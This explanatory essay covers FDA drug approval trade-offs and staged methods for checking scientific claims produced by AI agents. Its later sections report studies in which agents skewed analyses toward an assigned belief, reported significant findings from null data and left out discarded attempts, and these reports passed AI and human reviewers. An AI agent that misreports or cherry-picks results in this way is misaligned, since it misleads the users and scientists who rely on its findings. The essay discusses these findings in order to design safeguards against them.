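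The FDA reports approving 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. Spending has grown much faster than approvals. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts the cost of bringing a late-stage drug to market at the largest companies at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. These companies' expected annual return on research fell from 10.1% to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without the new class of obesity and diabetes drugs, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%.

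Development also slowed again in 2025. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive, gives the total time as 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, equal to the 2022 peak. IQVIA first reported 9.3 years for 2024, so part of the apparent jump comes from revised data.

Much of the added time went to enrolling patients and to gaps between trials. Enrolment took 16.3 months, up from 14.9, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps grew by three months. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) had put those gaps at about 17 months in total. Companies need some of that time to study one trial before designing the next, but they could shorten the rest without weakening any test. IQVIA sells services for running trials, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, though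 the delays it describes are plausible.

### The victims nobody can name

Critics of the FDA argue that its officials have a reason to be too slow. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that when the agency approves a harmful drug, reporters can interview the victims' families and Congress can question the officials responsible, but when it holds up a good drug, patients die of their disease and their families may never learn that a treatment existed.

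Henry Miller, a former FDA official quoted in the essay, led the team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. Reviews then took more than two and a half years on average, but the team was ready to recommend approval after four months. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

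Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) calls the patients who die waiting an "invisible graveyard". It also describes the economist Casey Mulligan's point that people who can't get a treatment turn to substitutes, which may be untested too. For example, before Covid-19 vaccines were available, governments closed schools and patients cancelled medical appointments, and no regulator required trials of either.

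The argument about incentives is convincing, but the essay goes too far in claiming that mistaken approvals correct themselves, because the victims of a bad drug can be as hard to see as the victims of delay. Nobody noticed that encainide and flecainide were killing heart patients until a randomised trial revealed it.

### Should a deadlier disease have an easier test?

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) tried to weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, instead of fixing the false positive rate at 2.5% for every disease. They estimate that the best rate is 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

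An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, explains the method. It assumes that a drug has a 50% chance of working and chooses the trial size and threshold that minimise the expected harm:

½ × *N* × (*c*₁*α* + *c*₂*β*) + harm caused by the trial itself

Here *N* is the number of people with the disease, *α* is the false positive rate and *β* is the chance of rejecting a drug that works. The harm per patient is *c*₁ if regulators approve a useless drug with side effects, and *c*₂ if they reject a good one. The trial also does harm by exposing participants to a drug that may be useless and, if the drug works, by delaying it for everyone else. Each extra participant lengthens the delay.

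Montazerhodjat and Lo took *c*₂ from US data on death and disability, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They set *c*₁ at 0.07, the average severity of harm from medical treatment. The table shows some of their results.

| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Best false positive rate | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
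| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, missing a good drug does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one, so the model allows many more false positives. Even so, all six trials in the table have a power of more than 98%, compared with the usual 80% or so.

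The 27.9% threshold depends heavily on the assumption that half of all drugs work. If only one in ten worked, it would let through about 25 useless drugs for every 10 good ones, and recalculating it for a trial of the same size gives roughly 9%. The model also uses the same side-effect figure for every drug, although many cancer drugs are highly toxic, and it ignores how companies would respond. Tetenov estimates that above a threshold of about 15%, the cost of a trial no longer deters companies from testing drugs they know are useless, and 28% is well above that.

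These objections weaken the numbers more than the principle. A patient with months to live and no other treatment can reasonably accept a greater risk of taking a useless drug than someone with mild diabetes can.

### When early access did harm

Early access to a treatment can harm even patients with a deadly disease. In the 1980s and 1990s, tens of thousands of American women with breast cancer received very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow or blood stem cells. Early studies without random assignment had impressive results, and lawsuits pushed insurers to pay. Because women could get the treatment anyway, researchers struggled to recruit them for randomised trials. Most of the main trials, which reported results from 1999 onwards, found no survival benefit over ordinary chemotherapy, and the treatment itself had killed some of the women.

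Haste can also harm healthy people. In 1976, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated. That risk might have been acceptable in a severe epidemic.

Covid-19 brought similar pressure. In March 2020, the FDA authorised emergency use of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine on little evidence. It also let doctors give more than 70,000 patients plasma from people who had recovered. The programme had no randomised control group, so even with that many patients, nobody could tell reliably whether the plasma worked.

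### How RECOVERY saved time without giving up randomisation

The British RECOVERY trial, which later confirmed the benefit of baricitinib, answered both questions. Researchers at the University of Oxford enrolled the first patient in March 2020, nine days after drafting the protocol. They designed the trial for overloaded hospitals:

- Doctors filled in short online forms, and a computer assigned each patient at random to usual care or an added treatment.
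- Several treatments shared one control group, so fewer patients were needed than in separate trials.
- The main outcome was death within 28 days, which researchers could largely obtain from national health records.
- Researchers could drop a treatment or add a new one without setting up another trial.

In June 2020, about three months after the first patient joined, the team announced that the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths. Among patients on ventilators, 29% of those given the drug died, compared with 41% on usual care. Patients who didn't need oxygen got no benefit and may have been harmed, so giving the drug to everyone would have been a mistake. The same month, the team reported that hydroxychloroquine didn't save lives, and the FDA withdrew the drug's authorisation. The trial later found no survival benefit from plasma either.

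The trial wasn't blinded, but that matters little when the outcome is death. It had advantages that most trials lack. The disease was common, the outcome came quickly, and the first drugs tested were already on the market with well-known side effects.

Better drug candidates alone would not make other trials this fast. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo responds to a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that better AI-designed drugs could cut trials to one year. Osteoporosis is a counterexample. Its rat model predicts human results unusually well, and about 84% of its Phase 3 trials succeed. But fractures are infrequent, so a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Companies may not run a test this slow and expensive, even if the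 drug is likely to pass.

### One pivotal trial instead of two

The FDA has tried to reduce delay and cost. In June 2025, it announced a voucher scheme meant to cut the review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two. In September 2025, it said that for some very rare genetic diseases, a single trial could be enough, even without a separate control group, if other evidence strongly supported it.

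In February 2026, Makary, the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad, the head of its centre for biological products, announced a broader change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). The agency would normally require one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as animal results, data on how the drug works or results from similar drugs. The revised draft guidance of June 2026 sets out this route in more detail, and comments on it closed in September. The FDA says the final version will replace guidance from 1998.

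Congress has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out, so the new default did not change the law. Practice had already shifted too. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 one was the most common number of studies supporting an approval. The medical news service AJMC expects the new default to matter most for common diseases, because drugs for cancer and rare diseases often needed only one trial before.

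Prasad and Makary accept that a second trial cuts false positives from 250 to 6 in 10,000 useless drugs. But they argue that companies today seldom test inert substances, that biological evidence can also show whether a drug works, and that two badly designed trials can both mislead. They put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. The FDA may still ask for a second trial if, for example, the first measured only a surrogate outcome or the drug's mechanism is unclear.

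How much protection the change removes depends on how many of the drugs tested work. About a fifth of single-trial successes are false if one drug in ten works, but about 3% are if half do. Confirmatory evidence can make up the difference only if it separates good drugs from bad ones. Torcetrapib's animal results and effects on cholesterol were encouraging, but the drug failed. The change may also save less time than money, because companies can run two pivotal trials at once, as Biogen did with aducanumab.

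Kaplan worries that approvals based on fewer studies rest on weaker evidence of safety and effectiveness. In Al-Faruque (2026), *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, former senior FDA officials also object to how the agency developed and announced the policy. The newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills calls for rigorous standards applied consistently to all new products.

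### When is an agent's claim worth testing?

The same trade-off applies to claims by AI agents. Suppose 70% of an agent's claims are false and acting on a true one gains 100 units. Suppose also that a test costs 5 units, catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones.

If the user loses 100 by acting on a false claim, the test prevents an average loss of 63 per claim (0.7 × 0.9 × 100). The user also loses an average of 3 because the test rejects some true claims (0.3 × 0.1 × 100). After paying 5 for the test, the user is 55 better off per claim than by acting on every claim. If the user loses only 5 by acting on a false claim, the test prevents an average loss of 3.15, which is less than its price.

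A user can also ignore the claim, so the table compares all three choices. Each figure is the average gain or loss per claim.

| Choice | False claim costs 100 | False claim costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without testing | −40 | +26.5 |
| Ignore the claim | 0 | 0 |
| Test, and act if it passes | +15 | +21.7 |

Compared with acting untested, a test is worth running when

*f* × *d* × *H* > *C* + (1 − *f*) × *r* × *V*,

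where *f* is the share of claims that are false, *d* the share of those that the test catches, *H* the harm from acting on one, *C* the cost of the test, *r* the share of true claims it rejects and *V* the value of a true claim. In this example, testing pays once a false claim costs more than about 13.

Delay reduces the value of testing. If waiting for the result reduces a true claim's value by a fifth, the gain from testing falls from 15 to 9.6. If the claim loses more than about 56% of its value, ignoring it becomes the best choice. Acting on the claim without testing it would still lose 40 on average, so urgency alone doesn't justify skipping the test.

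The hardest number to estimate is *H*, which depends on how soon someone would notice the mistake and whether they could undo it. *H* also grows if other people or agents build on the false claim before anyone corrects it. A claim therefore deserves more checking when an error would do more harm or be harder to reverse. An agent's advice on a drug dose deserves more checking than its suggestion for speeding up a program, because a programmer can restore the old version if the change fails, while a doctor may be unable to reverse the harm to a patient.

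## How could AI-generated science be checked in stages?

Researchers have proposed most of the parts of a staged system for checking AI-generated science, but nobody has shown that the parts work together. The parts that require the fewest resources are a plan recorded in advance and an audit of the agent's logs, which can expose false reports and attempts the agent didn't report. Checking a claim about patients also requires data the agent never had, new experiments and a trial.

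### Why discarded attempts matter

Suppose an AI agent searches health records for existing drugs that might slow a retinal disease. It tests 60 drugs and reports that people taking one of them, a blood pressure drug, lost their sight more slowly (p = 0.01). If all 60 drugs are useless, the probability that at least one gives a result this strong is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%, compared with 1% for a single test. The paper and its final code could be identical whether the agent tested one drug or 60, so a reader needs to know about the other 59 tests.

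Agents make this kind of search cheap. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents real datasets and one of two opposing beliefs, such as that immigration raises or lowers support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 analyses and reported one, for about $1.68. The agents weren't asked for a particular result, but their reports leaned towards the assigned belief. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 reports, and most of the human experts who read a sample of 40 passed 31 of them. The reviewers saw only a summary of the final analysis, with about as much detail as a typical publication gives.

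Counting the attempts is necessary but may not be enough. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four recent agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported significant results in 54% to 98% of runs. Some corrected for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem, because they had chosen which tests to run after looking at the data.

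Unlike a human analyst, an AI agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on random parts of the data to check whether it chooses an analysis more often when the result looks good. If it chooses the analysis twice as often on favourable samples as it does overall, they correct a p-value of 3% to 6%. In simulations, this correction brought the false positive rate close to the intended 5%. The correction doesn't work if the user rewrote the instructions after seeing early results, because the user's decision can't be rerun.

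### What the proposals of 2026 require

Ding and colleagues rank checks in eight tiers by how hard they are for an agent to pass without being right. Proof checkers come first, followed by software tests, then physical experiments and simulators. Human experts are sixth, and a model's own opinion is last. The ranking applies to individual claims, so claims in the same paper can fall into different tiers. For example, an experiment may confirm that a drug kept cells alive while nothing checks the agent's explanation of how it did so.

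The ranking is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it doesn't measure how much we can learn about patients from each check. Software tests rank above laboratory experiments, and none of the eight tiers is a randomised trial. Ding and colleagues also propose a checklist for authors that includes the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them. By their count, the method for selecting results is already disclosed for 16 of 24 systems, although a second reader agreed with the first on only 60% of a sample.

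*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) focuses more on records and responsibility. Mo proposes that research tools automatically log an agent's prompts, outputs and decisions. Every result would get automated checks, people would inspect random samples and anything suspicious, and high-stakes claims would get a full review. A named person would be responsible for each AI contribution. Mo has not tested this system, but cites Luo and colleagues' finding that logs and code reveal faults that are not visible in the finished paper.

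Logs can't show whether a correctly reported association is misleading. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) recommends that researchers who report agent-assisted biomedical analyses include their best attempt to refute their own claim. Readers should treat the claim as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

To show the need for this, Fa and Culjak told two agents to find opposite results in the same US health survey. One found that people with more vitamin D had slightly fewer symptoms of depression (p = 0.0006), and the other found no association (p = 0.855). These results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's 95% confidence interval includes the first agent's estimate. The first agent estimated that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for each 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, and the second agent's interval, in the same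 units, runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 higher. The second agent had mainly found a less precise analysis. The demonstration shows how easily an agent can produce the finding its user wants, but it doesn't test whether attempted refutations would catch more false claims.

Scientists have little reason to refute claims if nobody rewards them for it. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes some ten thousand AI agents working in labs that compete for computing time. Agents acting as skeptics can win funding to replicate or refute other labs' results, and the system records their negative results as contributions. The skeptics never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check.

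This is the only one of the four proposals with a running system. One lab had reported a small gain from building a language model out of a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. A second lab rebuilt the experiment, counted the computing used to train the small model, and reported the same quality for about 30% less computing overall. Other labs that tested the claim didn't all agree, and the person who oversees the system has invited proposals for work to settle it. The papers have had no outside review, and Asaria and colleagues have not compared their system with other ways of organising agents. The labs were also less independent than intended, because they shared computers. One agent came across another lab's experiment, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited the results.

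### A budget for false discoveries

An agent that works for months never has a final list of tests to correct for. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, uses a method known as LORD, which treats the tolerance for error as a budget. The aim is to keep the false discovery rate, the average share of reported findings that are false, below a target such as 5%. Each test spends part of the budget, and each discovery pays some back. The significance threshold for test number *t* is

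*α*(*t*) = *W*₀ × *γ*(*t*) + (*α* − *W*₀) × [*γ*(*t* − *t*₁) + *γ*(*t* − *t*₂) + …],

where *α* is the target, *W*₀ is the starting budget, *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the positions of earlier discoveries, and *γ* is a series of shrinking weights that add up to 1.

In Sargsyan's example, an agent tests five ideas for improving a program that classifies wines, with a 5% target and a starting budget of 0.5%. The first idea passes its threshold of 0.027% with a p-value of 0.009%, which raises the next threshold to 0.247%. The second idea's p-value is 4.8%, which would pass the usual 5% test but fails here.

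Sargsyan also simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 were true. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | True effects found | False discoveries | Share of discoveries that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold for every test | 128 of 200 | About 90 | 41% |
| LORD, with a 5% target | 58 of 200 | Fewer than 1 | 1.1% |

The budget prevents about 90 false discoveries but also loses 70 true ones. A laboratory looking for ideas to test cheaply might prefer the first method, while a journal that expects readers to rely on its results might prefer the second. Other methods are designed to waste less of the budget. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses one called SAFFRON, which counts large p-values to estimate how many of the tested ideas were false.

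A budget can't correct for a flawed test. When Sargsyan scored five ideas for the wine program with a common test that wrongly treated 30 overlapping samples as independent, three passed easily, with p-values below 0.01%. None of the five passed a valid test. A budget also fails if a user can open a new one after a run of failures, so someone else should keep track of it.

### Adding up the evidence for one claim

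LORD is a method for choosing which of many claims to accept, while POPPER is a method for gathering evidence about a single claim. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced POPPER, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories. One AI agent works out what the data should show if the claim is true and designs a test. Another agent runs the test and reports a p-value. POPPER converts this into an e-value, a number whose average is at most 1 if the claim is false. In the example below, the formula is *e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*).

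POPPER multiplies the e-values into a running product, much like the score that Chugg and colleagues proposed for drug trials. It accepts the claim if the product reaches 10. If the claim is false, there is at most a 10% chance of this happening. The table shows the agents' tests of whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, an immune signal.

| Test | p-value | Multiply by | Running total |
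|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gene's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Is the gene active in the same tissues as genes in the pathway? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that change the gene's activity also affect the pathway? | None reported | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare variants of the gene affect related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

The published total implies that the third test, which has no p-value, halved the score, as the first did. POPPER counts discarded attempts this way, so every failure makes the claim harder to accept.

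On three sets of problems, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of false claims and 58% to 64% of true ones. Nine computational biologists did about as well on one of the sets but took almost ten times as long. Without its AI checker, which discards irrelevant tests, POPPER accepted up to 34% of false claims.

These error rates cover only mistakes caused by chance. Huang and colleagues created the false claims for their test by shuffling the data, which also removes any misleading associations that real data contain. Fa and Culjak point out that POPPER has so far worked only with existing databases and has run no physical experiments. The 10% limit also applies to each claim separately, so POPPER could accept 100 of 1,000 false claims. Someone using it on that scale would also need a limit on errors across all the claims.

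### One claim through five stages

The blood pressure drug example shows how the stages could fit together. Suppose the agent's paper rests on two results: people taking the drug lost their sight more slowly, and the drug kept retinal cells alive in an experiment by the user's laboratory. The claim and its numbers are invented.

| Stage | Who controls the evidence | What passes | Error it catches | How it could fail |
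|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded plan | A public registry, which dates the plan | A plan that fixes the patients, outcome and analysis and lists earlier attempts | Switching the outcome or analysis later | The user files many plans or omits attempts |
| Audit of logs and code | A computing service that writes the logs; an outside auditor | Numbers that match the runs, and attempts that match the plan | Wrong numbers, undisclosed runs | The agent ran other analyses elsewhere |
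| Test on unseen data | A hospital network that never shared its records with the agent | Slower loss of sight in a single run of the planned analysis | Lucky results | Both sets of records have the same bias |
| Replication | A second laboratory with new cells | A similar effect, with random assignment and blinding | Luck or mistakes in the first laboratory | Cells in a dish respond differently from a living eye |
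| Patient trial | Doctors at the trial sites; a monitoring board; the regulator | Better sight on the drug than on placebo | Bias in the records, effects that occur only in cells | The trial is too small, too short or uses a poor surrogate |

A recorded plan gives less protection when an agent can finish the analysis in minutes, because its user can see the result before registering the plan. In experiments that use language models, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this problem by having researchers commit to a plan before the model for the final test exists. The equivalent for the retinal claim would be a plan to analyse records that the hospitals have not yet collected. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for studies of how agents behave, which could be adapted for studies that agents carry out.

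In the second stage, suppose the auditor finds that the agent tried three definitions of sight loss for each of the 60 drugs, making 180 analyses. If these were independent, the chance of at least one result as strong as p = 0.01 would rise from 45% to 84%. This doesn't refute the claim, but it shows that the original p-value was weak evidence for it. The user corrects the plan, and the claim goes forward as a hypothesis.

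The hospital network then runs the planned analysis once. If the agent has to work on the same computer as the test data, software can hide the data from it. Sargsyan built such a barrier, and the agent's code couldn't read the data file even when given its exact location. The barrier can't hide public data that the agent can get another way.

If the drug passes, luck is a much less likely explanation, but bias is still possible. People who take blood pressure drugs see their doctors regularly, so they may also get their eyes treated sooner. Hospitals everywhere would have the same pattern in their records. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) recommend using old data and simulations to weed out weak ideas, but not to replace experiments.

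The next table follows 1,000 such claims from the third stage onwards. Suppose the test on unseen data passes 80% of true claims, 80% of biased claims and 2.5% of chance findings. Suppose also that the laboratory passes 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and that the trial passes 90% of true claims and 2.5% of false ones.

| | True | False because of bias | False because of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
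| Before the test on unseen data | 20 | 100 | 880 |
| After the test on unseen data | 16 | 80 | 22 |
| After laboratory replication | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| After the patient trial | 12 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

The test on unseen data removes nearly all the chance findings but leaves most of the biased ones. Together with the laboratory stage, it cuts the number of trials from 1,000 to 23, but the three stages also reject 8 of the 20 true claims. The laboratory's 10% error rate is probably optimistic, given how often promising results in cells and animals have failed in patients.

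Because doctors already prescribe the drug, the trial could probably skip some early safety work, but it might still take years if the disease progresses slowly. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that the number of volunteers is limited. If agents propose treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from. Whether a claim deserves the next stage depends on the resources the test needs and the harm that a mistake or a delay could cause.

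### What the FDA asks of AI evidence

The FDA would judge the drug mainly on its trial results, wherever the idea came from. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance on AI models that help to show whether a drug is safe, effective or well made. The guidance would apply to an AI program that measured retinal damage in the trial's eye scans, but not to the agent's search for a candidate, because it doesn't cover the use of AI to discover drugs.

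Under the FDA's draft guidance, the company first defines the question and the model's exact role in answering it. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. Riskier uses need stronger evidence that the model is reliable. A model that reads scans would need less evidence if two doctors also read every scan than if it alone determined the trial's result. FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and does not bind companies, even in final form.

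Epstein and Niazi wrote in their August 2026 essay for the Petrie-Flom Center that the FDA had "begun issuing guidance" on AI and should move much faster. They support judging each model for the specific decision it informs. They also want companies to test models against real patient outcomes, not just against other models, and to show reviewers the training data, assumptions and known weaknesses.

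### Who could require the stages?

Most of science has no regulator that can block a claim, but journals, funders and users each control something researchers want. Journals could require papers by AI agents to include a dated plan, a count of attempts, logs and code that runs. Mo notes that no major journal requires logs. Fa and Culjak suggest that reviewers then use their own agents to try to refute the main claim. Medical journals got far more trials registered when they made registration a condition of publication. But their poor record on switched outcomes, where a paper reports different outcomes from the ones registered, shows that someone also has to check.

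Funders could include the cost of replication in the original grant and pay hospitals to run outside analyses on their private records. Users may have the strongest incentive to insist on checks, because they lose money or harm patients if a claim is wrong. A drug company can refuse to start a project until another laboratory has confirmed the finding, even if a journal has already published it.

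Strict rules could discourage exploration, which is one of the things agents do best. Gunsilius and colleagues acknowledge that fixing every analysis in advance would make an agent much less useful, and Mo worries that researchers who expect early scrutiny will avoid risky ideas. Mo proposes letting agents explore freely and applying the strict checks when someone asserts a result. The 180 analyses in the retinal example were legitimate exploration, as long as the user disclosed them. Logs could also stay sealed until the user submits a claim.

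Mo admits that checks could also favour large institutions. Computer checks can be inexpensive, since rerunning an agent 100 times would cost $168 at the price Miao and colleagues paid. Laboratory replications and trials cost far more, and a hospital network with unseen records would gain power over whose ideas get tested. Mo suggests offering subsidies and introducing the rules gradually.

A subsidised checking service could soon have too many claims to check. In the system run by Asaria and colleagues, one small call for proposals drew close to a hundred, because agents can write them at almost no cost. They are considering an application fee, a limit per lab and a quick first screening. A fee would be hardest on poorer groups. A limit would be fairer, but the service would need a way to stop one group from applying under several names.
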